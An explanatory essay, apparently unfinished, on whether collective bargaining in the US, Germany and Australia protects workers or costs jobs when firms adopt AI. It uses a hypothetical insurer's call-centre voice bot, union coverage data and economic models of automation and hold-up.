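# How collective bargaining affects job cuts, pay and office mandates when firms adopt AI

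## Collective bargaining and its place in restructuring decisions

Collective bargaining is the negotiation of pay and working conditions between a union acting for workers and one or more employers. A firm that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) may cut jobs, change pay, redesign tasks or order staff back to the office, and a union with bargaining rights can contest some of those choices. The term *AI-related restructuring* covers any change to headcount, pay, tasks or place of work that an employer makes, or says it makes, because of AI. Whether bargaining softens these changes is disputed, partly because the law lets unions negotiate over only some management decisions.

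### Terms

Bargaining normally ends in a collective agreement, which Americans call a union contract. The OECD (2021), an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines this as a written document that binds both sides for a set time. Some agreements cover a single firm. A sectoral agreement, which unions sign with an association of employers, covers a whole industry, such as metalworking. A worker or union that believes the employer has broken the agreement can file a formal complaint, called a grievance. If the two sides cannot settle it, under many agreements it goes to arbitration, where an outsider makes a binding decision. Management rights cover whatever the law and the agreement leave to the employer alone.

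Union density is the share of workers who belong to a union, and coverage is the share who work under a collective agreement. Coverage can be much higher than density because in much of Europe an agreement applies to everyone in the firms that signed it, whether or not they are union members.

The staff of one workplace elect a works council, which is separate from a union. The council has legal rights to be informed and consulted, and to veto decisions on some subjects. In Germany it may not call a strike.

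### Where leverage comes from

An employer has reason to listen to a union when ignoring it would cost more than listening, and the oldest way for a union to impose that cost is to strike. A strike hurts the employer less when the workers are easier to replace, so automation weakens the union. For example, a strike by call-centre agents is less disruptive if a bot can already answer their calls. Many agreements also contain a peace clause, which means that once a union has signed, it cannot lawfully strike over matters the agreement regulates.

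Legal delay gets less attention but may matter more in AI projects. A firm that has signed with a software vendor and promised savings by a certain quarter loses money with every month of consultation, so the union can offer a quick settlement in return for severance pay, retraining or transfers. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority worried that a duty to bargain over closures could give unions "a powerful tool for achieving delay".

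### An imaginary call centre

Suppose an insurer employs 400 call-centre agents. In January its board approves the budget for a voice bot, assuming that the insurer will need 150 fewer agents. Managers sign with a vendor in March and start a pilot in April, in which the software also transcribes and scores calls taken by humans. In July they freeze hiring. In September they decide how many people to make redundant and the criteria for choosing them. They tell the staff in October and send the dismissal notices in November.

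The insurer commits its money by March, but staff don't hear about the job losses until October. Workers' options depend largely on how early in that process the employer's legal duties begin.

AI projects are often hard to spot. Cazes (2023), in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that AI may arrive through an update to software already in use, so nobody treats it as a new technology requiring consultation. The employer may also be unable to explain the system to worker representatives because the developer has not disclosed how it works.

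### United States: the decision or only its effects

American private-sector workers without a union have almost no way to influence restructuring decisions. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but gives workers no say in the layoff itself. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* described the act as a law built for factory closures.

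Where staff have a union, the employer must bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment (mandatory subjects). The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces this duty, sets out the rules in *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative*. With a few exceptions, the employer may not change a mandatory subject until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock, and it must provide relevant information when the union asks. The employer may change the "scope and direction" of the enterprise without bargaining over the change itself, but it must bargain over consequences such as severance and retraining, which is called effects bargaining.

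The company in *First National Maintenance* was losing money on a contract to clean a Brooklyn nursing home, and it told its roughly 35 workers there that they would lose their jobs in three days. Their newly certified union asked for a delay to negotiate, and the company refused. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over the decision, because closing part of a business for purely economic reasons resembles deciding whether to be in business at all. The company did have to bargain over the effects of the decision, "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

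The justices asked whether bargaining would benefit labour relations more than it would burden the business. They contrasted the cleaning firm's case with *Fibreboard* (1964), in which a company had handed its maintenance work to a contractor. That company had to bargain over the decision itself because its plant still needed the maintenance, it invested no capital, and it wanted cheaper labour.

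The voice bot fits neither case well. It resembles *Fibreboard* in that callers still need answers and the business case rests on labour costs, but the insurer is also investing capital and changing how it serves customers. The NLRB treats subcontracting as open to bargaining when it merely substitutes one group of workers for another, which a bot does not do. In a footnote, the Court listed automation among the decisions on which it took no view, leaving each case to its facts. A cautious insurer would bargain over the whole plan, while a bolder one would call the bot a change in the direction of the business and offer to talk only about severance.

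Even when a union has a clear right to bargain, the employer need not agree to anything and may impose its last offer after a valid deadlock. It is also unclear what counts as bargaining at a meaningful time. The 1981 opinion cited one Board ruling that accepted one week's notice of layoffs and another that found two weeks' notice of a plant closing inadequate, though a court refused to enforce the second. A union can also lose its right to bargain by staying silent. The Court cited a Board decision that a union had waived bargaining by failing to anticipate a shutdown despite advertisements, equipment sales and layoffs. A union at the insurer would risk losing its right in the same way if it watched the pilot from April without asking for anything.

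The union may also have given up the right to bargain when it agreed to the contract. Many agreements contain a management-rights clause that reserves, for example, "methods of operation" to the employer. Under the rule the Board restored in *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), such a clause excuses the employer from bargaining only if the union clearly and unmistakably gave up its right. The NLRB's *Board Returns to 'Clear and Unmistakable Waiver' Standard* explains that the previous test, adopted in 2019, had made it easier for employers to avoid bargaining over workplace changes. Under that test, a vague clause might well cover voice bots even if it was written before anyone at the firm had heard of them.

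The stricter rule may not last. Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, noted that Senate votes in August 2026 gave Republicans the three Board votes that tradition requires to overturn precedent, and predicted a return to the 2019 test. The rule still stood at that point, and the first precedent the new majority overturned was on discipline for outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Enforcement has also been patchy. The Board could decide no cases for 345 days because it lacked a quorum, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*, and such delays greatly weaken a right to timely bargaining.

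### Germany: early consultation and a narrow veto

German law gives staff more and earlier opportunities to intervene, provided they have elected a works council. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*), the employer must inform the council of planned technical systems and working methods, expressly including AI, early enough for the council's objections to influence the plan. The insurer would therefore have to inform the council well before the pilot. When the council has to assess an AI system, section 80 lets it call in an expert at the employer's expense.

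The veto comes from section 87, which covers technical devices that monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Software that scores agents' calls does that, so the insurer cannot switch it on without the council's consent. If they fail to agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. The veto covers monitoring, not job losses, but a council that can delay the pilot is well placed to raise job losses too.

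The council has weaker powers over the redundancies. In companies with more than 20 eligible employees, sections 111 and 112 oblige the employer to negotiate over whether, when and how to carry out a major change. The employer can ultimately refuse to compromise on the change itself, but the conciliation committee can impose a social plan, which compensates employees who lose out. The 150 dismissals out of 400 jobs are well above the threshold for this. The employer must then hear the council before each individual dismissal, and under section 102 a dismissal without that hearing is void. An objection from the council does not by itself prevent the dismissal. A German works council therefore cannot stop the insurer from cutting the jobs, but it can delay the cuts and make them more expensive.

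### Australia: consultation after the decision

Australian duties to consult cover many workers who have no union, but they begin later. Awards, which set minimum terms by industry or occupation, contain a consultation clause, and agreements at individual firms must contain one too. Under the standard award wording, the duty starts once the employer has made "a definite decision" to introduce major changes, including changes in technology, that are likely to have significant effects on employees. The employer must then give written information, discuss ways to soften the effects and consider what the staff propose. The insurer would date its definite decision to September, while a union would date it to January.

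The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, handles the disputes that follow. Under section 389 of the Fair Work Act 2009, a dismissal is not a genuine redundancy if the employer skipped the consultation that an award or agreement required, or could reasonably have moved the worker to another job. An eligible worker can then claim unfair dismissal. An employer planning 15 or more redundancies must also notify and consult the unions whose members are affected (section 531). The Commission cannot order reinstatement or severance pay for a breach of that duty alone, and it can arbitrate a dispute under an agreement only if the agreement allows it to. Commonwealth Bank's 2025 dispute over a call-centre voice bot went to the Commission.

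### How many workers bargaining reaches

American unions represented 16.5 million wage and salary workers in 2025, or 11.2% of the total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). These workers included 14.7 million union members (10.0% of the total) and 1.8 million non-members whose jobs were covered by a union contract. The Economic Policy Institute's *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* uses the larger figure, which is sensible because everyone in a bargaining unit gets the terms the union wins. The Bureau's detailed tables give both measures by occupation and industry.

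| United States, 2025 | Union members (%) | Members and other workers under a union contract (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public sector | 32.9 | 36.4 |
| Private sector | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Telecommunications (industry) | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Office and administrative support (occupation) | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| Computer and mathematical (occupation) | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Insurance (industry) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Finance (industry) | 0.8 | 1.1 |

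The figures that Axios quoted, 4.4% for computer occupations and 1.1% for finance, count all the workers whom unions represent. The first groups workers by occupation, so it includes programmers at any firm or public agency. The second groups them by industry, so it includes everyone at a bank, from tellers to executives, but it leaves out insurance. Computer workers rarely organise, in part because high pay long made a union seem unnecessary.

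Small differences between these rates are weak evidence because only a quarter of the monthly household sample answers the union questions, and a government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey. The missing month seems to have had little effect on the national total. When the Economic Policy Institute dropped October from the 2024 data as well, the rise in represented workers was 439,000 instead of 463,000.

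Collective agreements cover most employees in several European countries. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* (2026) puts coverage in 2024 at 100% in Belgium, 98% in France and 92.1% in Spain, against 49% in Germany. The list omits countries without a national minimum wage, such as Sweden and Italy. Across OECD countries, the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* reports average coverage of 33.6% and average union membership of 15%. Sectoral agreements explain most of the difference. Employer associations sign these agreements for all their affiliated firms, and some governments then extend the terms to the rest of the industry.

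High bargaining coverage does not mean that anyone will negotiate over a particular firm's voice bot. The OECD cautions that high coverage can hide weak unions or expired agreements whose terms still legally apply. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues report that Italy, Slovenia and Portugal have little firm-level bargaining, and that higher-level agreements mostly regulate it strictly. A French worker with a negotiated pay scale may have no more influence over the software than an American worker, unless a local union or works council takes up the matter.

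### Why "AI-related" is hard to establish

An employer that dismisses 150 agents usually has more than one reason, and the reason it announces is partly a message to investors. Axios reported that companies use AI as a pretext for layoffs to appease Wall Street. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, found similar scepticism among labour economists and industry leaders. Some cuts follow automation, but others appear to reverse over-hiring during the pandemic or free up cash for AI investment. Cuts made to fund AI are hard to classify because they happen because of AI even though no software has taken over the work.

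The opposite error is probably as common. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and forgone hiring than in dismissals. The insurer's July hiring freeze is an example. It produces no dismissal notices, is not counted as an AI layoff, and gives a union much less to object to.

The way an American employer describes its plan also affects the union's legal claim to bargain over the decision. Describing the plan as a saving on labour costs strengthens that claim, while describing it as a new direction for the business weakens it, though both descriptions may be true of the same plan.

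National data do not yet show large job losses from AI. According to SIEPR, unemployment among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, slightly less than the 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report any effect on employment, and as many report gains as losses. One study found that firms adopting AI grew their workforce by 10% over the following two years, though growing firms may simply buy more software. These figures run to mid-2026 at the latest, and the closure of a few hundred call centres could easily fail to show up in averages this broad.

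The signs of harm are clearer among young people. Unemployment among recent graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment fell among early-career software developers and customer service representatives, while it held steady or grew among older colleagues in the same jobs. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and could account for part of this. After controlling for such factors, the researchers found a notable decline only from 2024, when AI was a more plausible cause. If AI is the cause, the people losing most are job applicants whom no union yet represents.

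### Three positions

Evidence on what bargaining does to these outcomes is thinner still. In 2023 Cazes found no econometric research on worker representation and AI adoption, and turned to studies of industrial robots instead. Three positions compete:

- Bargaining protects workers, because an employer that must consult, negotiate and pay for displacement cuts fewer jobs and treats those affected better.
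- Bargaining costs jobs, because higher pay and slower change give firms a reason to automate, invest elsewhere or stop hiring.
- Bargaining reaches too few workers to matter much either way, because most of the jobs exposed to AI, above all in IT and finance, have no union to bargain for them.

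## The case that bargaining protects workers

When an employer replaces a worker with software, it keeps the savings and the worker bears most of the loss: a period without pay, often a lower wage in the next job, and skills that are no longer in demand. Supporters of bargaining argue that a union makes the employer bear part of that loss, so it cuts fewer jobs and drops projects that were barely worth doing. The argument rests mainly on economic models and interviews with managers, with some data on German firms, and little of this evidence measures AI directly.

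Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders make the unions' case in *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief from the Economic Policy Institute. Its co-publishers include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the technology arm of the largest American union federation. Poydock and Sanders argue that workers need "countervailing power" because employers are bringing AI into a labour market already tilted against them. They also argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that a union lets them act on that knowledge. The underlying diagnosis is in the institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, which attributes slow wage growth to policy decisions that weakened workers and says technology has little to do with it. According to another of the institute's reports, if the imbalance lasts,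 employers will use many of the new tools in "zero-sum ways" that hold wages down.

### The decision rule

The economic version of the argument does not depend on a view about who deserves more. Let *w* be the yearly cost of employing a worker and *a* the yearly cost of the system that would replace that worker. Let *c* be the displacement cost per year that bargaining imposes on the employer, including severance, retraining and delay. The firm automates the job if

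*w* − *a* > *c*

Suppose an agent at the imaginary insurer costs 60 a year (all figures are in thousands). One system could take over complaint calls, but staff would have to correct it constantly, bringing its cost to 58 a year per job. Another could handle changes of address for 45. With no union, *c* is 0 and the insurer installs both, since the first saves 2 per job and the second saves 15. If bargaining sets *c* at 10, the insurer installs only the address system, because the complaints system would now lose money. A one-off severance payment of 40 per worker has the same effect if the system runs for four years, since it adds 10 a year, ignoring interest.

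Bargaining makes it more expensive to replace the agents, so the insurer has a financial reason to keep them even if nobody there cares about them. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) includes the same effect in a model of competing firms, where severance is subtracted from the saving on each automated task and firms automate less as a result. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) describes the effect as a higher profitability threshold for marginal investments, and its results for German works councils broadly fit that description.

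### So-so automation

The complaints system is an example of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly. In their framework, automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labour. The displacement effect is the work that people lose to machines. The productivity effect comes from lower costs, which let a firm cut prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines cannot do. If a job cost 60, a saving of 15 might pay for some of that growth and a saving of 2 would pay for almost none, but the agent loses the job either way. In a later survey, Restrepo found wide qualitative support for the framework's implications, particularly the displacement effect.

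The case for bargaining depends heavily on this idea. If many AI projects are so-so, a modest *c* saves many jobs and society gives up very little. If most systems cost 5 instead of 58, a *c* of 10 stops none of them. Workers would still get severance and retraining through bargaining, but they would lose their jobs. Even when bargaining does stop a system, the effect may be temporary. Once the price of the complaints system falls from 58 to 48, the system saves 12 and the insurer installs it, so the union has delayed the job cuts but not prevented them.

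According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu's own example is Tesla's decision to fully automate its California assembly plant. This led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted the mistake. The example fits the decision rule awkwardly, because firms act on the savings they expect. A manager who wrongly believes that a system will cost 45 installs it even when *c* is 10. It might have helped if someone from the shop floor had explained why the machines would jam and management had believed them.

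### Worker voice

In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, the economists Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear (1995) conclude that workers tell management more when they have some control over how it uses the information. Workers often keep useful knowledge to themselves because someone who shows the boss a faster method may get a lower piece rate or a faster assembly line in return. At the insurer, the agents know which callers the bot will misunderstand, but an agent who expects to lose the job to the bot has no reason to help train it.

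Job security adds to this. Workers who expect to stay benefit from the firm's later success, so they have more reason to learn skills that are useful only there and to make concessions that help the firm invest. For example, an agent who expects to be dismissed in November has much less reason to retrain for a job alongside the bot than one who will still be there in three years.

Consultation may also produce options that neither side had thought of. In interviews with managers in 1991 and 1992, Freeman and Joel Rogers heard of a company that needed to save a set sum to keep an engineering facility open and let its workers devise the plan. Some schemes that management had thought infeasible worked. Nearly every manager, however, named the time consultation takes as a major drawback. The longer it takes, the more it has to improve the decision to be worthwhile. Freeman and Lazear compare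 the choice to that of an American football team with time for either two plays without a huddle or one with it. If the huddle raises the chance of scoring on a play from 29% to 50%, it is just worth holding, because the chance of scoring on at least one of two hurried plays is slightly less than 50%.

Freeman and Lazear argue that firms may not give workers a voice without a law or a union, even when doing so would increase the total gains, because the power that comes with it also changes how the gains are divided. Suppose a firm keeps 90 of a surplus of 100. A works council raises the surplus to 110 but cuts the firm's share to 75%, which leaves the firm with 82.5. The firm will refuse the council even though the two sides together would be better off. American history fits this reasonably well. At their peak in the 1920s, councils set up by employers covered about 10% of workers in manufacturing,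 mining, transport and utilities. Most firms abandoned them over the following decade, and many withdrew the councils' powers and cut pay and jobs when business worsened.

Freeman and Lazear's model of works councils supports union bargaining less than it appears to, because its councils cannot strike or negotiate wages. They thought such councils fit best where pay is settled outside the firm, and left open whether they would work in the United States. They also knew of no statistical study showing that sharing information through councils raised the joint surplus of firms and workers, though a study of similar committees in Japan linked effective committees to higher profits.

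Better data exist on workers' seats on German company boards. In a research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), firms with worker representatives had 2–8% more value added per worker and more capital, with no sign of lower revenue or employment. This is evidence against the fear that worker power drives investment away. But the representatives did not appear to raise workers' bargaining power over wages, so the finding supports the argument about voice but provides little evidence about a union that imposes a large *c*.

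### Whether the cost matches the loss

The decision rule gives good results only if *c* is close to what displacement really costs. Suppose each displaced agent loses 10 a year, and add up the gains and losses of the insurer and its agents for one job of each type:

| Cost that bargaining imposes (*c*) | Systems the insurer installs | Combined yearly gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | −3 |
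| 1 | Both | −3 |
| 10 | Address changes only | +5 |
| 20 | Neither | 0 |

A token payment only transfers money, and an excessive one blocks a worthwhile project. What the union obtains depends on its leverage, which may have little to do with its members' losses. Engineers who are hard to replace can demand generous severance even though they find new jobs quickly, while call-centre agents in a town with one call centre lose far more but have much less leverage. The form of the cost *c* also matters, because severance goes to the worker, while delay costs the employer money that the worker never receives.

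Freeman and Lazear expected this problem. In their model, employers grant workers less power than is best for both sides together, and workers would take too much if given the choice. They suggest that some average of the two positions would be closer to the best outcome. That gives supporters of bargaining a decent reply in the American private sector, where most workers have no union and *c* starts near zero, but a less persuasive one where workers already have strong protection.

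Some losses fall on people the union does not represent. Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism* describes an agreement in German telecommunications that requires automation to reduce subcontracting before it affects employees. The employees gain from this, but *c* is zero for the subcontractors' staff, whose jobs go first.

Job applicants are in a similar position, because an employer that freezes hiring pays no severance. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market of 300 people in which AI systems compete for vacancies and a firm dismisses a worker if the wage saving over 12 periods exceeds the firing cost. With AI at 70% of the human wage, 12.2 fewer people had jobs. Raising the firing cost from 2 to 8 ended the dismissals and more than halved the loss, to 5.0, and the remaining loss came entirely through hiring.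 But with AI at 90% of the wage and the lower firing cost, dismissals also stopped and 22.4 fewer people had jobs, because firms expanded less and AI systems still filled many of the openings. The parameters are stylised, so the results illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast for a real labour market. An agreement that also protected the number of posts would give applicants some protection.

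Displaced workers can also harm each other's prospects by competing for the same retraining places. In the model in Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026), one extra displacement at the peak of the transition costs other displaced workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, compared with 0.46 five years later. If average earnings were 60, the peak figure would be about 77, more than seven years of the *c* in the insurer example. A union at a single firm has no reason to bargain for that much on behalf of people it doesn't represent. However, supporters of bargaining can use the same model to argue for delay. When the main phase of adoption takes 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force permanently rises from 8% to 26%, even though the total number displaced is the same.

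Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that layoffs also hurt other firms, because laid-off workers spend less and most of the missing sales would have gone to competitors. With their illustrative parameters and a wage of 60, a displaced worker loses 42 after finding other income and would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so industry sales fall by 21. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses 3 of this and its rivals lose 18. Severance of 10 restores 5 of the industry's sales and reduces the rivals' loss to just under 14. Bargaining would have to replace all of the worker's lost income to remove the problem. Workers at the rival firms still have their jobs and wages, so they have no claim against the firm that automated.

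### Whether the union can spot weak projects

Poydock and Sanders are right that workers know how AI changes their jobs, but that is only half the information needed to apply the decision rule. A customer service agent can tell that the complaints bot annoys customers but cannot see the vendor's price, and as Cazes noted, even the employer may not understand the system well.

A union does not always need to know how much an AI project will save. If it negotiates a fixed severance payment for every displaced worker, the employer weighs that payment against its own estimate of the savings and drops projects that would not cover it. The union needs to know much more when it bargains over each project separately, or when management says a call centre will close unless it adopts AI, because managers have a motive to make that claim whether or not it is true.

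Freeman and Lazear consider a firm that asks its staff to work faster. Suppose workers value a normal pace at 10, a fast pace at 6 and losing the job at 2. If they cannot verify the firm's finances, they will refuse to speed up whenever they think business is more likely to be good than bad. When they guess wrong, the firm closes and everyone loses. Workers who can see the accounts agree to the fast pace only when the firm needs it. In interviews, managers said councils were especially good at conveying bad news, because staff found them more credible than management. A firm will still disclose its accounts less often than it should, because if it discloses them in bad years, workers can infer that the other years are good. Freeman and Lazear therefore see value in a legal duty to disclose, which would help a union judge a threat to close. It would not help much when management has itself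 misjudged how much an AI system will save.

### Rivals without a union

Suppose a competing insurer has no union and installs both systems. On complaint calls it pays 58 per job and the unionised insurer pays 60, a gap of 2. On address changes it pays 45 and the unionised insurer pays 45 plus a *c* of 10, a gap of 10. The union therefore puts the firm at a greater disadvantage on the good project it allows than on the weak one it stops. The gap never exceeds *c*, and if *c* is severance, the gap ends once the firm has paid the severance off. A profitable insurer might tolerate that for four years, but a call-centre contractor that bids for work on price might not last that long.

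In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm gains little by keeping its workers while its rivals cut theirs. It forgoes the cost saving and still loses sales when the rivals' former employees spend less. Its own workers' bargaining power cannot change what the rivals do.

How much this matters depends on the industry. Axios reported that unions represent about 36% of education, training and library workers. Many of these workers are employed by schools that seldom compete on price. In finance, where unions represent very few workers, almost any unionised firm competes with non-union firms.

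Supporters reply that firms can compete on something other than labour costs. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes bargaining and minimum standards as "productive constraints" that push employers to invest in workers' skills and discretion and to compete on quality. This is plausible for complicated insurance claims, where customers may stay with a company whose agents can solve their problem, but much less so for routine work such as changes of address. For routine work, the better answer is to impose the same *c* on every firm, which is why the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* favours industry-wide agreements.

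## The case that bargaining costs jobs

The decision rule *w* − *a* > *c* treats pay as fixed, but unions usually try to raise it. Opponents of bargaining argue that this reduces employment in two ways. The employer may invest more in automation to replace workers who have become expensive, or it may invest less overall because it expects the union to claim part of the return. The case rests mostly on theory, supported by data on factories, patents and national economies, and hardly any of it concerns AI.

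### Union pay in the decision rule

The wage mark-up, *m*, is the percentage by which union pay exceeds what similar workers earn without a union. Including it, the firm automates a job if

*w*(1 + *m*) − *a* > *c*

Suppose the insurer's agents win a mark-up of 10%, so each costs 66 a year instead of 60. If displacing an agent costs 10 a year, the insurer still rejects the complaints system at 58, because it saves only 8. If displacement costs 4, the insurer installs that system and would even install one costing 61, which saves 5. A non-union insurer, whose agents cost 60, would refuse the system at 61. The unionised firm would then be paying more for software than its rival pays people for the same work, which is worse than so-so automation.

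More generally, a non-union firm installs any system that costs less than *w*, and a unionised firm installs any that costs less than *w*(1 + *m*) − *c*. Bargaining therefore reduces automation only if *c* > *mw*, meaning that the yearly displacement cost exceeds the yearly mark-up. In the example the mark-up is 6, so a displacement cost of 10 protects the agents' jobs, while a cost of 4 leaves them more exposed than they would be without a union.

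Severance may fail this test because the employer pays it once, while the mark-up recurs every year. A payment of 40 adds only 4 a year to the cost of displacement if it is spread over ten years instead of four. Ignoring interest, an insurer that plans more than six years and eight months ahead will automate more than a non-union firm. It has good reason to plan that far ahead, since it will probably replace an old bot with a newer one rather than with agents. When an agent retires, the insurer pays no severance, so any system cheaper than 66 can fill the vacant post.

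The argument that bargaining costs jobs is weaker if the union also makes its members more productive. If an insurer's agents earn 10% more but also settle 10% more complaints, its labor cost per complaint stays the same.

Higher pay can also reduce employment without any automation. In their research review *Unions and investment in intangible capital*, Cardullo and Sulis (2023) point out that a firm with higher labour costs may produce less and so need both fewer people and less equipment.

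### Hold-up

The second mechanism begins before the firm has bought anything. Suppose it is considering spending *K* on equipment that it could not resell, and expects the equipment to earn *R* after ordinary wages. Once the firm has spent the money, workers can threaten to strike and claim a share *b* of *R*. The firm will give in, because idle equipment earns nothing. If it foresees this, it invests only if

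(1 − *b*)*R* > *K*

With *K* = 100, *R* = 120 and *b* = 0.25, workers would take 30 and the firm would keep 90, which is less than the project's cost, so it does not invest and the surplus of 20 is lost. If workers could claim only 10%, they would get 12 and the firm would keep 108, leaving both better off. With these values of *K* and *R*, the firm invests only if *b* is below one-sixth.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. The economist Henry Simons described it in 1944. He saw no reason why well-organised workers in an industry with huge sunk investments should "ever permit a return on investment sufficient to attract new capital" (quoted in Card, Devicienti and Maida, 2013, *Rent-sharing, Holdup, and Wages*).

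*Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) shows formally that if contracts do not bind and the union has any power, the firm invests less than it would under binding contracts. The firm behaves as if capital cost more than its purchase price, and the difference grows with the union's power. Beyond a critical level of power, the union itself is worse off.

The problem depends on how much of its money the firm could recover if talks failed. In the version of the model that Card and colleagues use, a firm that can recover a share *s* needs a return of more than

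*K* × [1 + (1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)]

With *K* = 100 and *b* = 0.25, this gives:

| Share of the 100 the firm can recover | Return it needs | Firm's gain from a project that earns 120 | Workers' gain if the project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 133 | −10 | 30 |
| 40% | 120 | 0 | 20 |
| 80% | 107 | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 15 | 5 |

If the firm can recover everything it spent on the equipment, workers can claim a share only of the 20 left after that cost. The firm then makes every investment worth making.

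### Why hold-up can lead to more automation

Workers can hold up only equipment that needs them. A press that stamps car bodies stands idle if its operators strike, but a robot that has replaced them can keep working. *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022) models how firms choose between the two kinds of equipment. In the model, as workers gain bargaining power, firms buy fewer machines that need operators and more robots, especially where much of the investment can't be recovered. Hold-up can therefore reduce total investment while increasing automation. Cross-country data on robots broadly fit this prediction but do not establish cause. In the 2020 version, Presidente concluded that policies to strengthen workers' bargaining power might reduce their job opportunities.

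If the model carries over to AI, bargaining could push firms away from the kind of AI that unions usually prefer. Software that helps agents find answers is useless when they strike, which is when a voice bot is most useful. A manager who fears a strike may therefore choose the bot even if the software would otherwise be more profitable.

Job losses from stronger bargaining power may take years to appear. Caballero and Hammour (1998), in *Jobless growth*, argue that firms can do little about the equipment they already own, so when labour gains power, pay at first rises at the expense of profits. As the equipment wears out, firms replace it with technology that needs fewer people. Their main example is France, where workers won large pay rises after the general strike of 1968 and governments later restricted dismissals. Labour's share of business income rose from about 67% to 72% and then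 fell to 62%. Capital per unit of output rose from about 2.5 to 2.8 between the early 1970s and early 1990s, while the American ratio barely changed. Unemployment across Europe rose from below 3% in the 1960s to above 10% in the 1990s.

This history does not isolate the effect of bargaining. The French changes also included higher payroll charges and more generous unemployment benefits, and they coincided with two oil shocks and later with high interest rates. Caballero and Hammour reply that expensive borrowing should have led firms to use less capital, but firms used more. In their long-run simulation, however, unemployment rose no higher with labour-saving technology than with technology held fixed. The rise came from labour's stronger claim on investment, though they warn that other parameters would give a different result.

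Dismissal costs are among the largest causes of unemployment in the model, which weakens the case for a high *c*. An insurer that expects dismissals to be expensive is slower to hire, and its existing agents can demand more pay because they are harder to remove. However, in a published comment on the paper, Hall (1998) notes that the effect comes from costs that nobody receives, such as notice periods and legal procedures. Severance goes to the worker, so in this model it does not raise unemployment, provided that the two sides can adjust pay to allow for it. On this view, a union should seek severance and not pursue delay for its own sake, though the employer may agree to pay only because the union can threaten delay.

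### Whether rented AI escapes the problem

Firms often rent AI by the month, which should leave much less sunk money for workers to hold up. If the insurer can cancel the voice bot at a month's notice, the union cannot wait until the money is sunk and then demand a share of the return. Presidente makes a similar point about industrial robots, which firms can reprogram, resell or rent. In the model that Card and colleagues use, hold-up disappears when the firm can recover all its capital. Neither Presidente nor Card and colleagues discuss AI, so applying the point to software is an inference, but a fairly safe one.

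Some of the spending is still sunk. The insurer has to connect the bot to its claims system, clean up old records and test the result, and it may have signed a contract for several years. If these costs make up 20 of a total of 100, the insurer needs a return of 107. It would need 133 if it could recover none of the 100. A bank that builds its own system over three years would be closer to 133.

Renting AI does not weaken the substitution argument and may strengthen it. An insurer that can try a bot on one team and drop it if it fails takes little risk, so even a modest wage mark-up could prompt a trial. For most firms that buy AI from a vendor, the mark-up is therefore a stronger argument against bargaining than hold-up is.

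### Evidence on investment

Card and colleagues tested for hold-up directly by linking workers' earnings in the Veneto region of Italy to their employers' accounts. Workers did share in profits, with pay rising by about 0.4% when the surplus available to share rose by 10%. If workers had also captured the return on sunk capital, firms would have deducted less than the full cost of capital before sharing the surplus. The estimates suggest that firms deducted the full cost, about 10% a year, but are not precise enough to rule out some hold-up.

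One explanation is that workers accept lower pay before the firm invests, which offsets what they will claim later. The firm can demand this while it can still cancel the investment. Many Veneto firms began moving production to Eastern Europe in the 1990s, and anecdotal evidence suggests they used the threat of investing there to win concessions. An insurer that could send calls to a contractor abroad would have the same leverage.

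American evidence is less favourable to unions. In a study described by Cardullo and Sulis, Bradley and colleagues compared firms where a union narrowly won a recognition vote with firms where it narrowly lost. After a win, firms obtained 8.7% fewer patents, and patent quality, measured by citations, was 12.5% lower. The comparison is a good test because chance largely decides close votes. However, patents measure invention, not the purchase of technology such as a voice bot.

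The link is weaker elsewhere. In Britain, the negative correlation between unions and research spending disappeared once researchers accounted for unions being rarer in new and high-technology firms. Earlier German studies found no significant effect of works councils on physical investment. Across manufacturing in 11 OECD countries from 1980 to 2000, wider bargaining coverage was associated with lower investment, particularly where equipment was hard to resell. But the effect was much smaller in countries that ban strikes while an agreement is in force or require arbitration.

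### Long-term agreements

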